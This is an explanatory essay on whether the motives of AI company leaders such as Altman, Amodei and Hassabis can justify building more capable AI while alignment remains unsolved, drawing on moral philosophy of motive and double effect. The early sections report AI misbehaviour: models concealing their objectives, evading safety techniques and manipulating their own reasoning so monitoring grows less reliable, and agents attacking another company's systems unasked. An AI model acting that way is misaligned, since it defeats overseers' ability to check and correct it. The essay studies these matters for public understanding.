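# Can the personal motives of AI company leaders justify building more capable AI while safety is unresolved?

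## What is being built, and which safety problems are unresolved?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their leaders have said for years that the technology could kill very large numbers of people. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They have gone on building more capable models since then, for reasons that include curiosity, the hope of curing disease and the belief that others would build the technology anyway. Whether such reasons can justify the work depends partly on what the companies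 are making and how well they can control it.

### Capability work and safety work

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that developers grow AI more than they design it. Engineers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times on very large computers. During pretraining, the model learns from vast amounts of data; in later stages, developers reward it for output they want. No engineer writes out the rules that the finished system follows, so developers have to find out by experiment what it can do and how it behaves. Pachocki concedes that the results sometimes surprise them.

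Capability work is research and training meant to make models able to do more. Safety work is meant to keep models from causing harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Safety researchers also develop ways to monitor models and stop people from misusing them.

Some work advances both capability and safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This counts as alignment because it brings the model closer to what its users intend. Pachocki notes that it was also key to training the early AI assistants, and so to making language models useful products. Pachocki describes concrete progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress". A leader who says that a capability project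 also serves safety may therefore well be right, though outsiders will often struggle to tell. But not every larger training run is safety work, since a developer can also make a model more capable without learning anything new about how to control it.

### What "unresolved" means at the end of 2026

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence (AI whose abilities exceed those of humans). Developers now have better techniques but still describe the same problem. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This position allows slower scaling, and even a little more at full speed, so it is not a call to stop.

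The difficulty is generalisation, or whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in situations unlike any it met there. Pachocki describes two main ways of training for alignment, and both run into this problem. In the first, an evaluator, usually another AI, grades the model's actions against a written set of principles and rewards it accordingly. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on how many situations the training covered. The second uses the data from which the model first learns, for example by adding material written to encourage good behaviour. But if developers later train the model hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its well-behaved-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal.

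Developers could tolerate imperfect training if they could reliably see what a model was doing, but they can't do that either. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a model, but Pachocki writes that its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and it avoids training on that text so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing out their reasoning.

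Anthropic disclosed something similar to investors in its October 2026 prospectus. According to Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Its models also write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. As a result, Anthropic warns in a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the document would be modest evidence on its own. It is stronger evidence because Pachocki, writing for a rival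 and under no such duty, reports the same trend.

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that a more capable and similarly misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage.

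The problem may still be soluble. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in 2026, significantly better aligned than its predecessor. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. In his view, the right choices can make the risk "very small". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Someone can believe that developers can make AI safe while accepting that nobody yet has a reliable method for systems much smarter than people.

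### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The distance between what developers believe and what they do became a public controversy on 8 September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In a thread of seven posts on the social network X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, he said, and the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The first post had drawn nearly 150 million views by the time of a column by Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*

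Employees had resigned in this way before, but this time senior staff who still worked at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In the same reply, which appears in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said he thought the risk from present models was low, a qualification that many retellings left out. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. On that view, most of the danger lies in models that nobody has built yet, so developers can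 still choose whether to build them.

Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote in a longer reply, in a personal capacity, that developers have methods that can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but none that can robustly align them. He said the plan, insofar as one exists, is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment training to align the next one better than people can align today's. Marks also reported that concern tends to rise with seniority, and that many employees desperately want to slow down. In July, more than 1,300 staff at frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). On 28 August, eleven days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

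In his thread, Coxon asked, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Marks also cited the race against less responsible rivals, as well as commercial incentives. The belief that rivals are dangerous is at least the kind of reason that could morally justify continuing, whereas commercial pressure explains why a company continues but does little to justify it.

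Critics of the companies suspect that talk of extinction raises valuations and invites regulation that suits the incumbents, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's case doesn't fit this well. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026), although he kept his equity in OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander also points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The exact figures deserve little trust because answers can change with the wording of the question. In a 2022 survey that Nolan describes,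 the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something comparably severe, but 10% when the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI. Such estimates reflect how worried researchers are more than how large the risk is, but they suggest that the worry is sincere and extends well beyond the companies.

Others in the field think the worry is mistaken. Olson quotes Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, who doubts that self-improving AI will bring the sudden leap Anthropic's staff expect and predicts bottlenecks that will take years to clear. If Masad is right, the developers are imposing a smaller risk than they think. Their conduct would still raise a moral question, because they are acting on their own beliefs about the risk.

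Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was concerned that a company under pressure would eventually cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility therefore rests on the decision to enter the race at all. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic responded by pointing to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Those measures concern how the company builds AI, rather than Coxon's main question of whether it should.

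### Motive, intention, justification and excuse

People arguing about the leaders often mix up several kinds of moral judgement. An everyday example can show the differences. Suppose two drivers speed through a town, one for fun and the other to get a badly bleeding passenger to a hospital.

A motive is what moves a person to act, such as the love of speed or the wish to save a life. An intention is what a person aims to do, including the means chosen. The second driver intends to reach the hospital by driving fast. Despite their very different motives, both drivers knowingly put pedestrians at risk as a side effect of their driving, without intending to.

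An act is permissible if it is not morally wrong, whatever it shows about the person who does it. A justification is a consideration that makes an act permissible. The passenger's wound may justify the speeding if saving a few minutes improves the chance of survival and the danger to everyone else is small enough. An excuse reduces blame for an act that was still wrong. A parent who panics over a child's broken wrist and runs every red light has no justification, since the wrist could wait, but most people would blame that parent less than someone who ran the same lights for a thrill.

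In another case, the thrill-seeker is driving the bleeding passenger. The driver knows about the wound but does not care and would have sped anyway, and the passenger reaches surgery in time. Perhaps the drive was permissible and only the driver's character is at fault, or perhaps the callous motive made the drive itself wrong. The leaders of frontier developers raise the reverse problem, since many of them profess admirable motives for work that may or may not be justified.

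The leaders' case raises four questions. The first is whether motives affect whether an act is right, or only what others should think of the person who does it. The second is how much risk anyone may impose on people who have not agreed to it, since even the driver with the dying passenger may not drive on the pavement at full speed. Leaders also argue that someone more reckless would build the AI if they didn't, so the third question is whether that makes it acceptable for them to build it. The fourth is who is to blame if the work turns out to be wrong, and how far a sincere wish to help reduces that blame.

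## What reasons do the leaders give for continuing?

The people who run frontier developers have explained themselves in essays, interviews, private emails and sworn testimony. Most give several reasons at once.

### Curiosity

Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, the technique behind today's models, has openly given curiosity as his reason for continuing. In 2015, while at Google, he spoke with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, at a Royal Society conference in London. A journalist standing nearby recorded the exchange in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could offer the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

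Hinton had little to gain from this answer and passed over reasons that would have made him look better, so there is good reason to believe him. But he didn't lead a company, and he expected AI to arrive no sooner than 2070, so he was not saying that he would risk a disaster within a few years for the sake of a discovery. He later used the common argument that somebody else would have done the work.

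Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it inside Google, spoke at the same conference. He summed up the company's mission as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else", and talked about artificial scientists that would work on climate change, disease and poverty. He gave a more personal reason to Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The "true reason" to build AI, he said, was to draw closer to "what might be called God", meaning the intelligence that may have designed everything around us (Council on Foreign Relations, *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*). Hassabis also described sitting at his desk at two in the morning and feeling that reality was "screaming at me". Knowles (2026) quotes this passage in *Unravelling the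 infinite mysteries of physics*, with some impatience at the book's religious language.

Mallaby concludes that Hassabis wants "scientific enlightenment, not money or power". Hassabis has kept working at DeepMind since making $136 million from its sale to Google in 2014, which fits that conclusion. But Knowles describes him as ruthlessly driven and competitive from childhood, and a review in The Wire complains that Mallaby's admiration sometimes becomes advocacy. The reviewers note that Hassabis disclaimed any interest in power for its own sake, yet quietly pushed out his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis seems to want to make the discoveries himself, a motive easily mistaken for curiosity. Someone who was only curious could be content to let another laboratory make them.

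Other leaders also want to take part in something momentous. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in a September 2026 interview, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, "I know this will be the most important work I ever touch." For Hassabis, taking part has become a kind of safety plan. He once hoped an international body would oversee the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to The Wire, he now says he will try to be in the room where people make the decisions.

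### Curing disease and other benefits

Amodei has tied his work to his own family. In September 2026 he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In November he added that he had started out as a biologist looking for better treatments, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that search more than anything else could.

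According to a 2025 profile in Big Technology, Amodei's father died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness. Within four years, a breakthrough turned the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei, who was studying theoretical physics at Princeton, switched to biology and later studied proteins around tumours at Stanford. He came to feel that biology was too complex for unaided human researchers. He switched some fifteen years before Anthropic existed, so it is very unlikely that he invented the motive for its investors.

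Amodei's history explains why he sees delay as harmful, since a difference of a few years would have turned his father's probable death into probable survival. It doesn't explain why he should run a company that builds some of the world's most capable general-purpose models. To justify that, he relies on claims about other developers.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who has worked for years on algorithms that improve AI automatically, has set out his reasons more systematically than most. He recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company devoted to self-improving AI, and people kept asking him why. In his reply, Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, says he has lost sleep over the question and counts himself among those who worry about the technology. He then gives three reasons, in this order:

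1. The potential benefits are tremendous and outweigh the risks. Clune writes of parents losing children to leukaemia, of Alzheimer's disease, and of people without clean water, food or schooling. He thinks superintelligence could relieve or end much of this, and could provide abundance without further damage to the planet.
2. Humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI. The best thing he can do, he believes, is to work hard at making it as safe and beneficial as possible.
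3. Self-improving methods can themselves make AI safer. He and colleagues have built tools that automatically search for a model's weaknesses and unexpected abilities, so that developers can fix them. One, called Rainbow Teaming, generates a wide variety of prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

The second reason weakens the first. If self-improving AI is coming whatever Clune does, so are its cures, and they give him a reason to build it himself only if his work would bring them sooner or make them more likely. His case therefore depends mostly on his claim that he can make the technology safer. The testing tools are real evidence for that claim, but they are for finding faults in existing frontier models, and a researcher could keep building them without starting a company to develop self-improving AI. Clune also gives no estimate of the risk, so readers can't check his judgement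 that the benefits exceed it. By the end of the statement he softens that judgement, writing that the benefits are "more likely to outweigh the risks".

Altman makes similar promises about medicine and expects AI to eventually contribute to cures for all diseases. But "we will not put the world in harm's way to get there," he said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In the same interview, he said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had never taken such a risk. A month later, he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people's freedom to use it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*.

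These two positions are compatible, because the bad things he listed to Politico were hacks, scams and misuse, which a society can survive. But both depend on a low estimate of the risk of extinction, which some of his peers don't share. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that Elon Musk estimates the chance of doom at 10% to 20% and Amodei at 10% to 25%. Neither estimate specifies a time period, so they don't directly contradict Altman. But if most of that risk fell within this decade, continuing the work would be unacceptable under the limit Altman himself set.

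### Distrust of other developers

Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later after a bidding war that included Musk. Fear of Google and DeepMind together led to the founding of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is an early form of the replacement argument, which holds that a developer may build a dangerous technology because someone else would build it otherwise. Altman also suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a non-profit, while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The email appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, which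 draws mainly on documents released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Musk's distrust was more personal. In April 2026 he testified in a federal court in Oakland, California, that the idea for OpenAI took shape after a heated argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk said that Page was not taking the risks seriously and had called him a "speciesist" for being pro-human, according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the jury this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. Musk was by then suing OpenAI and had an interest in presenting its origins as idealistic, but his emails from OpenAI's early days partly support his account. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won, with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

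By 2017, OpenAI's founders were applying the same suspicion to each other. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. They wrote that they shared this fear, so it would be a bad idea to set up OpenAI in a way that let Musk become a dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and in another message in the *OpenAI Email Archives* they asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk eventually left. OpenAI says he walked away when he did not get majority equity and full control, while Musk blames deceptive conduct by his former partners.

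Amodei, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, left with colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk launched xAI in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, traces OpenAI partly to distrust of DeepMind, and both Anthropic and xAI to distrust of OpenAI (*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, 2025).

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods and adopts responsible practices, and competitors copy them because they want to hire the same people. In his November essay, he denies that Anthropic means to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have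 done so. On this theory, Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His fallback argument is that stopping is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

This account is more careful than Coxon's, which was that his former colleagues believed they had to get there first. Both may be accurate, since a chief executive's theory may differ from what most employees believe.

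Altman now applies a version of the old argument against Google to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our principles* contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. In the Politico interview, Altman called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" to let a single lab in San Francisco keep the technology and hand out its benefits. His own early plans were less decentralised. In June 2015 he proposed to Musk that a group of five people, including the two of them, should decide how to use the technology whenever it was not obvious what was good for the world.

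These founders may all have been right to distrust one another, but each acted on that distrust by adding a competitor. Musk conceded to *The Economist* in July 2026 that the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic's later split from it had accelerated the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk has reasons to disparage his rivals, but here he was also criticising one of his own decisions. The emails show that the competition started immediately. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to its staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's chief executive declared a "code red" and told DeepMind to build its own language model, as Knowles recounts.

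### Häggström's four explanations

Häggström asks why the leaders carry on with work that he has already judged to be morally impermissible. He rules out ignorance, since they have warned of the danger so often. He then suggests four explanations and thinks that all of them play a part:

- the belief that someone else will do it anyway
- the belief within a company that humanity needs it to build superintelligence before its competitors do
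- a macho culture of "we can handle it" about solving alignment in time
- short-term pressure from the company and the market.

To illustrate the first motive, Häggström cites Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He compares it to a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, that people find deep things in science because it is possible to find them. Altman's remark fits curiosity at least as well as competition, but Häggström's list omits both curiosity and the hope of curing disease. He admits that speculating about other people's psychology can be uncharitable, and these omissions do make the leaders look worse than their own statements would.

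Häggström also warns that an explanation for behaviour "is not automatically an excuse for it". A debt may explain a theft without making it less wrong or the thief less to blame. When companies reason that others will build AI anyway, and the market rewards them for building it, he thinks they behave like someone who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. In that puzzle from game theory, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The players' reasoning both explains the bad result and causes it.

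### Three kinds of reason

The leaders' reasons, and the explanations Häggström adds, differ in what could show them to be true or false.

| Kind of reason | Examples | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the speaker | Curiosity (Hinton, Hassabis); the wish to do important work (Altman); commercial pressure and a "we can handle it" culture (Häggström) | Private records and costly choices, which reveal what moves a person |
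| Claims about benefits | Cures for disease (Amodei, Clune, Altman); tools that make AI safer (Clune) | Medical results; how many faults the tools find and how many developers fix |
| Claims about rivals | Nobody can stop AI (Altman, Clune); authoritarian states would build it first (Amodei); competitors copy good practices (Amodei) | How close rivals are, and what they do when one developer slows down or sets an example |

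Of the reasons leaders give, only claims about benefits and rivals can be checked against outside evidence. Hinton may really have found discovery irresistible, but that isn't evidence of how AI will affect anyone else. Whether such a motive could still make the work permissible is a question for moral philosophy. If Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, however, people can compare that claim with the progress so far. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structure of almost all known proteins, a large and undisputed gain for biology. But AlphaFold is a specialised system, so it lends less support to the claim that medicine needs ever more capable general-purpose models.

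Leaders' confidence about safety is partly a personal attitude, and Häggström treats it as a feature of company culture. But "we will solve alignment in time" is also a prediction, and the promised benefits depend on it, because nobody will benefit from new cures if developers lose control of the system that finds them. Outsiders should judge this prediction as they would any other claim about the technology.

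### Statements made while raising money

The leaders often need investors and staff when they explain their motives. Clune explained his after co-founding a company. Altman gave his September interview with a stock-market flotation ahead, though he told Shontell that the flotation was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen until 2027. Amodei published his September essay a month before Anthropic's prospectus came out.

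A noble purpose helps AI companies recruit, and at least one founder has said so. In December 2015, Musk and Altman were polishing the announcement of OpenAI as a non-profit that would work for humanity as a whole, free of any duty to make money. Musk wrote to Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The announcement may still have been sincere, since people often recruit with ideals they hold. But the founders would have had a reason to publish much the same words whether or not they believed them, so the words are weak evidence of belief.

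Brockman's private notes are better evidence because he did not write them for an audience. In September 2017, while the founders were fighting over control, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same entry he worried that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" as well as "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Brockman then wrote that if it became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". The judge quoted this note, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Brockman later testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

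The notes show that Brockman's motives included money and a wish to keep control away from Musk, but not that money was the main one. They became public through a lawsuit in which Musk's lawyers were trying to prove bad faith. The court never settled the matter because a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

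Outsiders can hold leaders to their public statements even when they doubt the leaders' sincerity. Altman has said that he would tell investors he was acting against their financial interest if safety required it, and Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Such promises are easy to make before anyone has to keep them, so a leader's later conduct will be better evidence of motive than the promise.

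Public statements and private notes cannot show which motive led a leader to continue. A founder may want to cure disease, get rich and beat a rival, and may not know which of these motives would have been enough on its own. Leaders may also deceive themselves. Even if they are completely sincere, their factual claims still need separate evidence. The death of Amodei's father is good evidence that he wants cures quickly, but it does not show how soon AI will find them or whether an authoritarian state would otherwise build more capable AI first.

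## Can a motive make an action permissible?

Suppose two people each run a frontier AI developer. They have the same evidence about what AI could cure and how it could go wrong. They train equally capable models on the same dates, run the same safety tests and release the same products. One is motivated by curiosity about how intelligence works, and the other wants to cure disease. Real leaders have mixed motives, which probably influence their decisions, but here only the motive differs. If the work would be wrong for the curious leader, could the wish to cure disease make it permissible for the other?

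Philosophers disagree about whether a person's state of mind can affect whether an act is permissible. Until about 1970, most moral philosophers thought that intentions could (McMahan, *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, 2009), but many now doubt it. Fewer have defended the similar claim about motives, such as compassion or curiosity.

### Judging the act and judging the agent

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that motive has "nothing to do with the morality of the action" but a great deal to do with "the worth of the agent". Someone who saves a stranger from drowning does the right thing, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. One critic objected that a tyrant might rescue an enemy from the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied in a later footnote that this rescue is only the first step of the torture, so the tyrant intends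 a different act. He thought a motive affects whether an act is right only if it changes what the person sets out to do. By that test, Mill would have to judge the two leaders' actions the same way, since they do the same things.

Mill, a utilitarian, judged acts by their effect on happiness. W. D. Ross rejected utilitarianism, but in *The Right and the Good* (1930) he also held that motive doesn't affect whether an act is right. He thought it affects whether the act is morally good, which he treated as a separate question. *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts* (Orsi) quotes one of his examples, a man who pays a debt. Paying is right, but any value the payment has in itself comes from the man's motive. In a passage reproduced on the blog Animal Ethics (2011), Ross complained that theories about acts and theories about motives had been "at cross-purposes" because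 they were about different things.

Ross also argued that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do, and nobody can produce a motive at will. A debtor can choose to pay today but can't choose to be moved by gratitude. Similarly, a leader can postpone a training run this afternoon but can't stop being curious by then. If duties cover only what people can choose, the leader's duty concerns the training run, not the motive for it.

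The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a medical example, which T. M. Scanlon discusses in Scanlon and Dancy's 2000 symposium *Intention and Permissibility*. A patient is dying in great pain and wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also cause death. The doctor on duty dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of the death. Thomson considers this a serious moral fault in the doctor, but it doesn't follow that the doctor may not give the drug, or that the patient must wait for a kinder doctor.

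Scanlon adds a wartime case. A commander asks the prime minister whether a raid on a munitions factory would be permissible. The raid would kill some nearby civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. It would be very odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on what the commander intends. An official deciding whether to license a large training run would be in much the same position. The official would want to know about the model's likely abilities, the safeguards and the benefits, and it would be just as odd to make the licence depend on whether the chief executive hoped for cures or for discoveries.

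According to Scanlon, motive often seems to matter because people use moral principles both to decide what to do and, afterwards, to judge how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. People may fairly criticize him for treating the money as a good enough reason, but the act was wrong because he had promised. Likewise, if a training run is wrong, it is wrong because it endangers people without sufficient justification. The leader's delight in discovery may explain why the leader ignored the danger, but it doesn't make the run wrong. And if curing disease can justify the run, the justification comes from the cures, not from the leader's compassion.

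Scanlon didn't claim to have proved that intention never decides whether an act is permissible. He thought it unclear whether anyone could prove that.

### When other people rely on a motive

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) developed this view by separating an act's permissibility from its meaning. According to Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, an act's meaning is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for a particular reason. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but nobody should feel safer around him. Our two leaders' work could also differ in meaning, since a parent whose child has leukaemia might reasonably feel warmer towards the leader who wants to cure the disease, even if both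 leaders' work is equally permissible or equally wrong.

Scanlon accepts that intentions can affect permissibility indirectly. They help to predict what a person will do next. If someone breaks a promise in order to hurt a friend, for instance, the friend has reason to expect more harm. Intentions also matter when other people rely on them. In one of the cases Lillehammer describes, a wealthy relative is generous to someone only because that person seems to care about the relative's health but actually cares about inheriting. Taking advantage of this mistake is wrong because of a more basic duty not to mislead people.

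Leaders of AI companies can commit this kind of wrong. If OpenAI's founders hadn't meant what they said in 2015 about working for humanity, people who joined because of those statements would have had a legitimate complaint. The curious leader in our example would wrong recruits and donors in the same way by pretending to be driven by the hope of curing disease. Honesty about the motive would avoid that wrong, but it wouldn't make the training run any safer. Someone who said openly, as Hinton did, that discovery was too sweet to resist might still put everyone in danger.

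Lillehammer thinks Scanlon still gives intention too small a role. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in disgust. This is true, and your friends would have found out eventually, but I say it only to humiliate you. Scanlon might say this is wrong because it breaks a general rule against exploiting other people's vulnerability. Lillehammer thinks it needs no deeper explanation, because the aim of humiliating you is part of what kind of act this is.

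This is a reasonable objection to the claim that intentions never matter in themselves, but it is less helpful to a leader who wants to justify dangerous work. An act is a deliberate humiliation only if someone means to humiliate, whereas a leader's hopes for a training run don't change what kind of act it is. Lillehammer's example also shows a bad aim making an act wrong, while the leader needs a good aim to make an otherwise wrongful act permissible.

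### Danger as a side effect

The best-known theory that gives intention a central role is the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The doctrine originated with the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. Philosophers often illustrate it with two bomber pilots. One bombs an arms factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, while the other bombs civilians to break the enemy's will. Even if both kill the same number of people, defenders of the doctrine hold that only the attack on the factory can be permissible.

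Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a widely used version by Joseph Mangan, published in 1949. A person may do something with both a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions:

1. The act in itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
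4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Training a model means running calculations on a lot of data, which isn't wrong in itself. The requirement of proportion already covers the danger, so the danger shouldn't also be part of how we describe the act, as it would be if a critic called training gambling with everyone's lives.

Neither leader intends anyone to die. One aims at understanding and the other at cures, and both would be horrified by a catastrophe. This would be true even if they correctly foresaw a disaster, because foreseeing a harm isn't the same as aiming at it. *Intention and Wrongdoing* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who fiercely opposed deliberately killing civilians but accepted that killing innocent people as a foreseen result of attacking military targets "is not necessarily murder".

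The deaths would also not be a means to either leader's goal. A surgeon who killed one patient to give that patient's organs to five others would need the death for the plan to work. AI developers don't need anyone to die, and a catastrophe would ruin their plans. Quinn (1989) explains in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that using people in this way is especially hard to justify because it involves an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes". A developer that released an unsafe model to study the injuries it caused would be making that presumption, whereas one that trains a model while hoping nobody gets hurt is exposing people to danger without using them.

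Both leaders therefore meet the doctrine's first three conditions, so whether they may proceed depends on proportion. Not intending harm isn't enough, though some defences of risky work assume it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misinterpretation, since a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain. Plausible versions of the doctrine, it adds, also require people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. It cites the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. A leader who could get most of the promised cures from a safer, specialised system would therefore have to consider building that instead.

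The leaders' motives could still matter if the "grave reason" had to be the leader's own. A leader who wants cures would then have a grave reason and a curious leader only a slight one, even though their work would lead to the same cures. This reading brings back Thomson's difficulty with the cruel doctor. Frugé (2019) notes in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* that many people find it absurd to make an act's permissibility depend on the agent's actual intentions.

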